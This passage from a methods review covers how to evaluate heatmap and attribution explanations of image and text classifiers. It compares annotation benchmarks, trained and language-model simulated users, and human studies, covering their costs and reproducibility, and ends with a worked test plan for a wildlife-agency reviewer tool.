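Reliability here is the share of the variation that isn't due to chance. In the ImageNet study, 161 people gave 30 answers each. The answers were spread over 450 photographs and five kinds of display, so each combination of photograph and display got about two. Suppose people's true accuracy varied between photographs with a standard deviation of 20 points around an average of 80%. With two answers per photograph, the reliability would be 0.4, and a true correlation of 0.35 between people's accuracy and a perfectly reliable score would appear as 0.22, the highest correlation Nguyen and colleagues found.

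Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, revealed only the highest-scored pixels of photographs of faces and asked 62 people whether the expression was happy or angry. People did consistently best with Guided Backpropagation and worst with the plain gradient, but the network's own performance on the same partly hidden faces gave no stable ranking of the methods. The comparison used only ten photographs, which is very few for an automated score. The task also favoured maps that leave a face recognisable, as Guided Backpropagation's sharp outlines do, whether or not the network used those pixels.

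A real threshold would also hide the link if most methods fell on the same side of it, and so would a floor. No map helped on the foxes, so there was no gain for any metric to predict. Comparisons of real methods can't test for a threshold, because nobody can place Grad-CAM or SHAP on the scale that Baer and colleagues used. To distinguish a threshold from a floor, an experiment would need more levels of correctness between 70% and 100%, and a rule easy enough that people with poor heatmaps still do clearly better than chance.

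## Replacing participants with recorded annotations or simulated users

Automated scores predict little of what people gain from explanations, and new user studies are slow and often too small. Some researchers therefore use methods between the two, such as comparing attributions with previously recorded human annotations, training a model to do the participant's task, or prompting a language model to simulate the participant.

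### Comparing maps with what people marked

Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, built a benchmark of 1,100 photographs and 400 texts. Ten online workers marked the areas or words in each that best represented its class. Adding up the ten annotations gives a mask in which a cat's face, which most people marked, counts for more than its tail. Anyone can then score a new method against the masks without recruiting people. An attribution map's error is the average absolute difference between the map and the mask over all pixels, after scaling both. Workers earned $0.40 for ten photographs and two practice ones, so the 1,000 photographs from the main collection cost about $400 in wages.

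Another 200 workers rated Grad-CAM maps of cats and dogs from 1 to 10 for how well the AI explained the object. Their ratings correlated at 0.43 with scores based on the masks and at 0.27 with scores based on the object's plain outline. The mask-based scores therefore moderately predict how highly people will rate a map.

Scores against annotators' masks do not measure whether a map shows what the network relied on, as Mohseni and colleagues acknowledge, though they use "correctness" for agreement with the annotators. Suppose a photograph has two pixels of wolf followed by two of snow, and the mask is (1, 0.5, 0, 0). For a classifier that relies only on the snow, like the one Ribeiro and colleagues trained, a correct map is (0, 0, 1, 1). Its error is (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.875. A copy of the mask would have an error of 0, and an empty map would have an error of 0.375. On this benchmark,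 a correct map for a classifier that relies only on the background will always score worse than an empty one, because the designers cut every mask to the object's outline to remove slips of the hand.

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018), an earlier version of the benchmark, LIME had a precision of 0.39 against human annotations of 100 photographs. Mohseni and Ragan took this as a sign that LIME had highlighted irrelevant regions. But they had asked people to mark the part they needed to recognise the object, and the network may have needed other parts.

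For text, DeYoung and colleagues' ERASER benchmark includes human rationales, passages that people marked as evidence for the right label. It scores agreement with these rationales separately from comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which depend on the model's output. An attribution can be correct without matching human rationales. In the beer reviews that Zhou and colleagues altered, for example, a correct attribution would highlight the articles "the" and "a", which no annotator would mark.

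Researchers still use recorded annotations to evaluate new methods. *GLIMPSE* (2025) compares its maps for a vision-language model with maps from people who had sharpened parts of a blurred image to answer a question about it. This comparison is a sound way to test plausibility.

### Training a model to do the participant's task

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, replace the participant with a machine-learning model, which they call an agent:

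1. Turn each question in the planned study into data, consisting of everything the participant would see (such as the input and its explanation) and the right answer.
2. Train a separate agent for each kind of explanation.
3. Measure each agent's accuracy on new questions. A much higher accuracy means that the explanation contains more information for the task.

They tried this on three tasks: predicting a model's output, saying whether raising one feature would raise the output, and detecting a fault in the training data. The fault was that 10% of high earners had their age replaced with the average. For the first task, they used Hase and Bansal's results from human participants. For the other two, they recruited 20 online workers per explanation.

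| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| | Anchors | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| Would raising a feature raise the output? | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| Is the training data faulty? | Output only | 67.3% | 40.7% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
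| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |

(Anchors gives a rule that is enough to fix the output. A GAM, or generalized additive model, adds up one curve per feature, and the curves serve as its explanation. The agents in the first two tasks had 16 training examples, about as many as the people had.)

Where agents differed widely on the second and third tasks, people did too, and those differences were statistically significant. LIME's success on the second task makes sense because the task concerns the slope near the input, which LIME estimates.

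Small differences between agents are much less reliable. With 1,000 training examples on the second task, the agents scored 64.9% with SHAP, 63.5% with GAM and 60.3% with no explanation, but the order was reversed for people. Chen and colleagues warn that such differences may not carry over to people.

The agreement on the first task is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent was given an explanation of each test input and Hase and Bansal's participants were not. With 100 training examples, the LIME agent was right every time, probably because it had learned to infer the output from the explanation.

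*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) avoids this leak by withholding explanations during the test. The model under study, the teacher, labels film reviews as positive or negative. An attribution method highlights 10% of the words in each training review, and a student model learns to predict the teacher's labels from these reviews. The student then predicts the teacher's labels for new reviews without highlights. The value of the explanations is how much more accurate this student is than one trained without them.

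The student can learn from highlights either through a penalty when its attention differs from them or through the extra task of predicting which words are highlighted.

To see whether the test could be gamed, Pruthi and colleagues highlighted the first tenth of the words in every positive review and the next tenth in every negative one. This gives away the label without explaining anything. With 1,000 training reviews and the attention penalty, one student reached these accuracies:

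| Highlights during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.5% |
| Label given away by position | 82.8% |
| Random words | 90.6% |
| LIME | 91.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 92.6% |
| Attention weights | 93.9% |

The rankings of the methods agreed fairly well across different students and ways of learning, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.52. They agreed less with the rankings from comprehensiveness and sufficiency (0.39). LIME ranked first on both of those scores. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to LIME being fitted to texts with words missing, which are similar to the texts those scores use.

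A gain in the student's accuracy does not prove that the highlights show which words the teacher used. Highlights made by people also helped a student predict labels given by people, raising its accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5% with 600 reviews. The teacher labeled 93.5% of reviews correctly, so highlighting opinion words would probably help a student predict the teacher's labels even if the teacher had used other words.

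Pruthi and colleagues also tested 30 crowdworkers, who studied 40 reviews with explanations and then predicted the teacher's output for 20 reviews without them. Average accuracy was 68% with LIME, 69% with attention weights and 75% with random words, and no difference was significant. These results neither confirm nor refute the students' ranking, because a study with ten people per group and a standard deviation of 20 points has 80% power only for differences of about 25 points, and the students' scores differed by two or three. The students also trained on at least 1,000 reviews, far more than a participant would read.

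### Asking a language model to take part

A language model can stand in for a participant without being trained for each task, and it can also answer questions about its opinions. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) used seven language models to rerun a study of two kinds of verbal explanation. The best two models reproduced six of the study's nine statistical conclusions. All seven did best at predicting outputs and worst when asked how confident they were.

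*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, tested 14 models on adaptations of five human studies. The average correlation between people's and models' rankings of the explanations was 0.65. GPT-5 mini had the highest average, 0.88. More capable models did not always match people more closely, since Claude 4.8 Opus averaged 0.61.

The figure of 0.65 is weaker evidence than it seems. Three of the studies rank only three conditions, and a random order of three conditions has a correlation of 0.5 or more half the time. In the study of loan advice, the correlation shows only that models reported less willingness to make costlier changes. It does not directly compare their answers with people's ratings.

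In one of the studies, which included a feature attribution, people had judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They did best with similar training examples, worse with no AI advice and worst with attributions. Four of the 14 models reproduced this order, and nine swapped two adjacent conditions. In a version with short biographies, the models did so well unaided that explanations had little room to help, and Kenny and colleagues left this version out of their main results.

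In another study, 70 healthcare professionals tried to improve a diabetes model. They did best when given both data statistics and SHAP-based explanations, but the rankings from two Claude models had a correlation of −0.5 with the human ranking.

Kenny and colleagues explain how a model can get the order right even when its scores are wrong. Let m₁ and m₂ be people's average scores with two explanations, with m₁ the larger, and let e₁ and e₂ be the model's errors in reproducing them. The order is certain to survive if

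|e₁ − e₂| < m₁ − m₂

Suppose people score 70% with one attribution method and 60% with another, and a language model simulating them scores 20 and 22 points too high. The model then gets 90% and 82%, in the right order. If people had scored 61% and 60%, the same errors would give 81% and 82%, in the wrong order. Across 26 comparisons, more models got the order right when people's scores differed more (a correlation of 0.54). Language models are therefore least dependable for choosing between attribution methods that help people about equally. Running the same model more times makes its ranking more stable but does not correct these errors.

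*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 and 48 people rate explanations on eight qualities, such as clarity and actionability (how much an explanation helps someone take the right next step). The correlation was 0.69 over 32 pairs of average ratings, one pair for each quality of only four explanations. Much of the agreement may therefore come from GPT-5.4 and the people both rating explanations as clearer than they are actionable, rather than from agreeing on which explanation is better. For actionability alone, the correlation was −0.89, though four points are too few to establish a pattern.

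GPT-5.4 also rated how closely each explanation reflected the model's reasoning. For SHAP and LIME, these ratings had a correlation of −0.13 with a feature-removal score. GPT-5.4 rated SHAP highest on this quality, but the prompt named the method, so the ratings may partly reflect SHAP's reputation. A language model, like a person, cannot tell whether an explanation is correct just by reading it.

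A language model may get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found this in a task about the accuracy of news headlines. An evaluator who uses simulated answers to plan a study could recruit too few people. If the true difference is half the simulated one, she needs about four times as many as she planned.

Language models' answers may also vary too little. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), 216 people disagreed significantly more in their ratings than 14 language models did. Simulated answers that are this similar would not show a split like the one between high and low scorers in Baer and colleagues' experiment.

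### Information that people do not use

If a simulated user succeeds, the explanation and the input together contain enough information for the task, but a person may still not notice or use that information. In Chen and colleagues' second task, LIME's scores were enough for an agent to answer 94.5% of the questions, but people answered only 69.4%. Participants' results varied widely, probably because many worked out how to use the scores and others did not.

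The gap between simulated users and people can be much larger. Suppose an attribution method raises the score of one corner pixel by a thousandth whenever the output is "wolf". An agent could learn to predict the output perfectly from that pixel, but nobody would see the change on a heatmap. A correct formula probably distracted Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' participants, but it is unlikely to distract a trained agent.

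An agent's failure is a better reason to drop an explanation, if the agent had enough training and a suitable design. Even then, people may know things the agent does not. Someone who sees three heatmaps that highlight snow can guess what is wrong with a wolf classifier, while an agent trained from scratch would first have to learn to recognise snow.

Language models have much of this background knowledge, and they may also overlook some of the same things people do. Only a comparison with people can show whether they do, and *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) recommends making one for every new application. There is little such evidence for heatmaps. Kenny and colleagues gave their models the attribution scores as numbers in text, and Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues' main comparison with people also used only text, so neither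 result shows whether a language model would notice the same things in a picture as a person would.

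## Choosing tests for a given claim and budget

No single test supports every claim that people make for heatmaps, so an evaluator has to start from what she wants to claim. Doshi-Velez and Kim state the general rule that "the evaluation should match the claimed contribution". Four common claims need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that does not |
|---|---|---|
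| The map reflects the model | The map changes when all the learned weights become random. Removing its top features does more damage than removing those chosen by a control. Its scores match a known answer on a similar network. | People find the map sensible or helpful |
| The map finds planted flaws | Scores are high on the flaw for models that use it, and low for models that do not | One striking example, or success with another kind of flaw |
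| People understand the model better | They predict its output on new inputs better than people who saw only outputs or placebo maps | Ratings of understanding or trust |
| People make better decisions | The intended users do the real task better than with the output alone or a placebo | Better predictions of the model, or more reliance on it |

Success in one row does not imply success in another. A map can highlight a planted flaw without anyone noticing it, so testing a claim that *people* find flaws requires participants who do not already know about them.

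Outperforming a no-explanation baseline is weak evidence that an explanation is good, because most explanations raise users' satisfaction regardless of their quality, as Shymanski, Brue and Sen argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025).

### What the tests cost

| Test | Networks to train | Other main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight randomisation | None | 18 maps per image for a network with 17 stages |
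| Deletion or ROAD | None | One run of the model per removal step |
| Planted feature | At least one per kind of feature | Building the altered data |
| BAM | 12, once | Little, as the trained models are public |
| ROAR with six methods | 150 | A map for every training image |
| User study like that of Baer and colleagues | None | £600 for 200 participants, plus staff time and ethics review |

The figure for ROAR comes from six methods, five removal levels and five repeats. The two controls, a random ranking and an edge filter, add another 50 networks. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 methods at these settings on three image datasets, which takes 450 networks per dataset. They say retraining is the most computationally demanding part of the test, but producing the maps also takes computation. Their version of Integrated Gradients took 25 steps, and the SmoothGrad variants of it averaged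 15 such maps, so each image needed 375 gradient computations.

Evaluating a seventh method requires training 25 more networks for ROAR but none for BAM, because BAM's twelve networks (an object model, a scene model and ten dog models) can score any number of methods. Testing another type of network with BAM requires training a new set of twelve.

Automated tests can cost more than human studies. Baer and colleagues paid each participant £3 for an estimated 20 minutes, and the median participant finished in about 12. At that rate, 200 participants would cost £600. The same money spread over 150 training runs is £4 per run, and training a large image classifier can easily cost more than that. But Baer and colleagues only needed people with a degree. If a study needed 200 specialists at £60 an hour, the same 20 minutes would cost £4,000.

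A study can also turn out to be too small. Baer and colleagues planned for a standard deviation of 17.3 points, but it was 23.7 in the group with fully correct heatmaps. If every group had varied that much, they would have needed almost twice as many people for the planned power. A pilot costing a few dozen pounds can reduce this risk.

### What another team can repeat

Anyone with the code, the weights and the random seed should get nearly the same deletion score. This is much harder without the code. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) describes an attempt to reproduce a small sample of 22 AI papers. The attempt succeeded at least partly for six of the seven papers that shared code and data, but for only five of the 15 that shared data alone.

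Nobody can repeat a user study exactly, because the participants will be different. A new sample also costs as much as the first. But if the data are public, other researchers can check the analysis for free. Baer and colleagues published their plan, anonymised data, analysis scripts and the code that generated the curves. Many other studies share much less. The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) found that user studies often leave out participants' characteristics, such as their familiarity with AI, or do not specify the procedure or the measures.

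An exact repeat also reproduces any bias in the test. A deletion score that favours scattered maps will favour them every time, and repeating it on one network gives no information about other networks. A user study at least gives a margin of error for differences between people. An evaluator can get a similar margin for an automated test by running it on several networks trained from different random seeds, though this requires extra training.

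### How many papers test with people

Suh and colleagues searched a large database of publications and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested human involvement, such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback", and 16 of these were off topic. Three people scored each of the remaining 237 and found that 128 had evaluated an explanation with people. Those 128 are 54% of the papers scored and 0.7% of all the papers found, and 13 of them did not report how many people took part. Of the 109 that had not evaluated an explanation with people, some had only compared explanations with human-annotated data, and others claimed that their method was explainable by design and needed no test.

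Suh expected 30% or 40%, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works. But 0.7% is best read as a lower bound, because the search terms did not include "user study" and the search could have missed papers whose abstracts used only that phrase. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share to only 7%.

Another survey suggests that the undercount may be about that large. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to review 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. The model found user studies in 11% of them, and its answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of 25 spot checks. The two surveys cover different papers, so their figures are not directly comparable, but both show that only a small minority of papers include studies with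 people.

### The dispute over what to do first

Yang and Kim want automated checks to come first, as a screen. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), at the US Food and Drug Administration, propose a similar order for medical devices in *Evaluating Explainability*. They would check whether a heatmap is stable, then plausible, then correct, and finally whether it helps clinicians. On synthetic mammograms, they found that heatmaps changed noticeably with radiation dose and image rotation even though the detector's accuracy stayed stable. Automated checks can detect such changes before anyone pays radiologists to review the heatmaps.

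Plausibility is a poor filter for a tool meant to expose a model's mistakes, because an attribution map that accurately shows why the model made a mistake may well look implausible. More generally, a screening test saves money only if it rejects the right methods, and automated scores have so far been weak predictors of how much explanations help people.

Suh and colleagues consider tests with people the "gold standard" for claims of explainability. They note that no drug company would release a drug based only on biological theory, simulations and trials on mice. The comparison is apt, but it also supports screening explanations before testing them with people, since drug companies run laboratory tests before human trials.

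Moshkovitz and colleagues think researchers have produced explanation methods faster than the foundations needed to judge them. Of the papers they surveyed, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test correctness, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation was supposed to achieve. They also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had either not tested correctness or assumed it. Eighteen had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and ten because rigorous research supported it.

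Deep learning also advanced before anyone had a theory of it, but Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that its progress was visible in rising accuracy on shared benchmarks, whereas explanation research has no such signal. They want researchers to test whether an automated score predicts success at a particular task, and then use it as a cheaper complement to human studies of that task. They do not ask for a pause in new methods. Their checklist has five items: a clear definition, falsifiable claims, a test of correctness, a real application and evaluation in context. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, adds that a good paper need not meet all five, and that the team's own papers don't necessarily do so.

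### Judging an explanation by the decision it improves

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, would judge an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision. The evaluator has to say what the person can do, what she does not know, and how good each action is in each case. If R is the best average score that anyone could reach with the given information, three values follow:

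theoretical value = R(input) − R(no information about the case)

complementary value = R(input) − R(people's own decisions)

behavioural value = people's score with the explanation − their score without it

Suppose a classifier names the animal in wildlife photographs and is wrong 20% of the time. A reviewer accepts or flags each label, losing 4 points for accepting a wrong label and 1 point for flagging a correct one. A reviewer who accepts every label loses 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points per photograph on average, and one who flags every label loses 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If the photographs are clear enough for an ideal reviewer to make no mistakes, the theoretical value is 0.8.

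Real reviewers without heatmaps might catch half of the errors and needlessly flag 5% of the correct labels. Their expected loss, and therefore the complementary value, is 0.1 × 4 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.44. If heatmaps help them catch 60% of the errors without adding needless flags, the loss falls to 0.36. The behavioural value is then 0.08, or 18% of the complementary value.

Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the input and the output gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. An attribution can therefore help only by getting people to use information they would otherwise have missed, so the possible gain is small when they miss little. Hullman notes in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that unless researchers calculate this possible gain, a disappointing study could mean either that the explanation was bad or that no explanation could have helped with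 the task.

The three authors applied this to earlier experiments. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, LIME's highlights raised their accuracy by 10 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), but randomly highlighted words also raised it by 7 points (3 to 10), so much of the benefit may not have come from LIME's scores. When people judged the sentiment of product reviews, no explanation raised accuracy by more than about a point. Guo and colleagues say their analysis would have predicted this, because the explanations added almost nothing to people's own judgements.

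This approach suits the last row of the claims table. It is harder to apply to an open-ended audit, where nobody knows which fault to look for or how serious missing it would be. An incorrect map that happened to help would also get full credit. Correctness still needs its own test if the developer claims that the map reflects the model. It also matters in practice, because help that does not depend on what the model is doing may disappear when the model changes.

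### A plan for a heatmap tool

Suppose the wildlife agency wants a heatmap tool for its reviewers. It claims that reviewers who see a heatmap with the label and the classifier's confidence catch more errors than reviewers who see only the label and confidence. It decides that the tool must increase the share of errors caught by at least 10 percentage points and increase needless flags by at most 5 points. At those limits the cost per photograph would fall from 0.44 to 0.40, so the tool would still be worthwhile. The thresholds below are examples, and the agency should set its own before it sees any results.

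1. **Check that there is room to improve.** Twenty reviewers judge photographs without heatmaps. *Stop if they already catch more than 90% of the errors, because a gain of 10 points is then impossible.*
2. **Randomise all the weights.** The agency compares each method's maps before and after, keeping the signs of the scores. As a yardstick, it also compares the maps of two classifiers trained from different seeds. *Drop a method if its maps for the trained and random networks are as similar as those for the two trained ones.*
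3. **Remove the highest-scored pixels.** As a control, it also removes pixels according to maps borrowed from other photographs, which have the same texture but little information about this one. *Drop a method that does no more damage than the borrowed maps.*
4. **Plant a flaw.** It trains three classifiers on photographs whose date stamp gives away the label and three on photographs whose stamp is uninformative, and confirms by changing the stamps that only the first three rely on them. *Drop a method that does not score the stamp clearly higher for those three. If no method is left, stop before recruiting anyone.*
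5. **Run the study with one remaining method.** Reviewers see the output alone, the output with a borrowed map as a placebo, or the output with the real map. If the share of errors caught has a standard deviation of 20 points in the pilot, each group needs about 63 people, or 189 in all.

The first four steps need at most seven or eight training runs, far fewer than ROAR. They start with the check that takes the least work to reveal a reason for abandoning the project.

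In the study, each reviewer could judge 40 photographs, half of them wrongly labelled, so that each person sees enough errors to analyse. The agency then has to recalculate the costs for the real error rate of 20%. People may look less carefully when errors are rarer, so if the result is good, the agency should also run a short trial in normal working conditions.

With 63 people per group, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 7 points. The agency can write down in advance what it will do:

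| Gain over the output alone | 95% confidence interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 5 to 19 | Adopt the tool, if the data also rule out a rise of more than 5 points in needless flags |
| 5 points | −2 to 12 | Report the result as inconclusive |
| 1 point | −6 to 8 | Drop the tool, because the data rule out a worthwhile gain |

Baer and colleagues used their 10-point margin in the same way. After an inconclusive result, the agency should not keep adding reviewers until the difference becomes significant, because testing even twice at the 5% level raises the chance of a false positive to about 8%. It can plan a second test in advance with a stricter threshold, or run a new study.

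If the real map beats the output alone but not the placebo, the tool may still be useful, but the agency has no evidence that the attribution itself helps. Asking reviewers to look at each photograph twice might work as well and cost less.

An agency with only 30 reviewers would have 10 in each of the three groups and a margin of error of roughly 18 points. It would do better to have each reviewer work under all three conditions, in varying order and with different photographs for each, even though one condition might affect the next.

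### What to disclose

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use attributions. They organise the underlying choices around five questions: what it means for a feature to be absent, what the input is compared with, which path leads from one to the other, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity a method passes back through the network. Lago and colleagues' scorecard adds the intended users, the task, the known limitations and how the validation was done. For the wildlife tool, a full report would include:

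- the claim, the costs and the stopping rules as written before the study, with the date and any later changes;
- the classifier's version, its training data, and its error rate in the study and in normal use;
- the attribution method, software version, baseline and explained output, the treatment of negative scores, and the colours and overlay that reviewers saw;
- the settings, controls and random seeds of each automated test, with the results of the methods that failed;
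- the number of reviewers, their experience and training, how the agency recruited and paid them, any connection with the tool's developers, and everyone excluded;
- the share of errors caught and the share of correct labels flagged, for each group separately and with confidence intervals;
- the kinds of photograph on which the tool did not help or made reviewers worse;
- the code, photographs, maps and anonymised answers, or the reason for withholding them.

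The agency should repeat steps 2 to 4 whenever it retrains the classifier. If the new classifier makes different kinds of mistakes, the old study with reviewers no longer supports the claim either.
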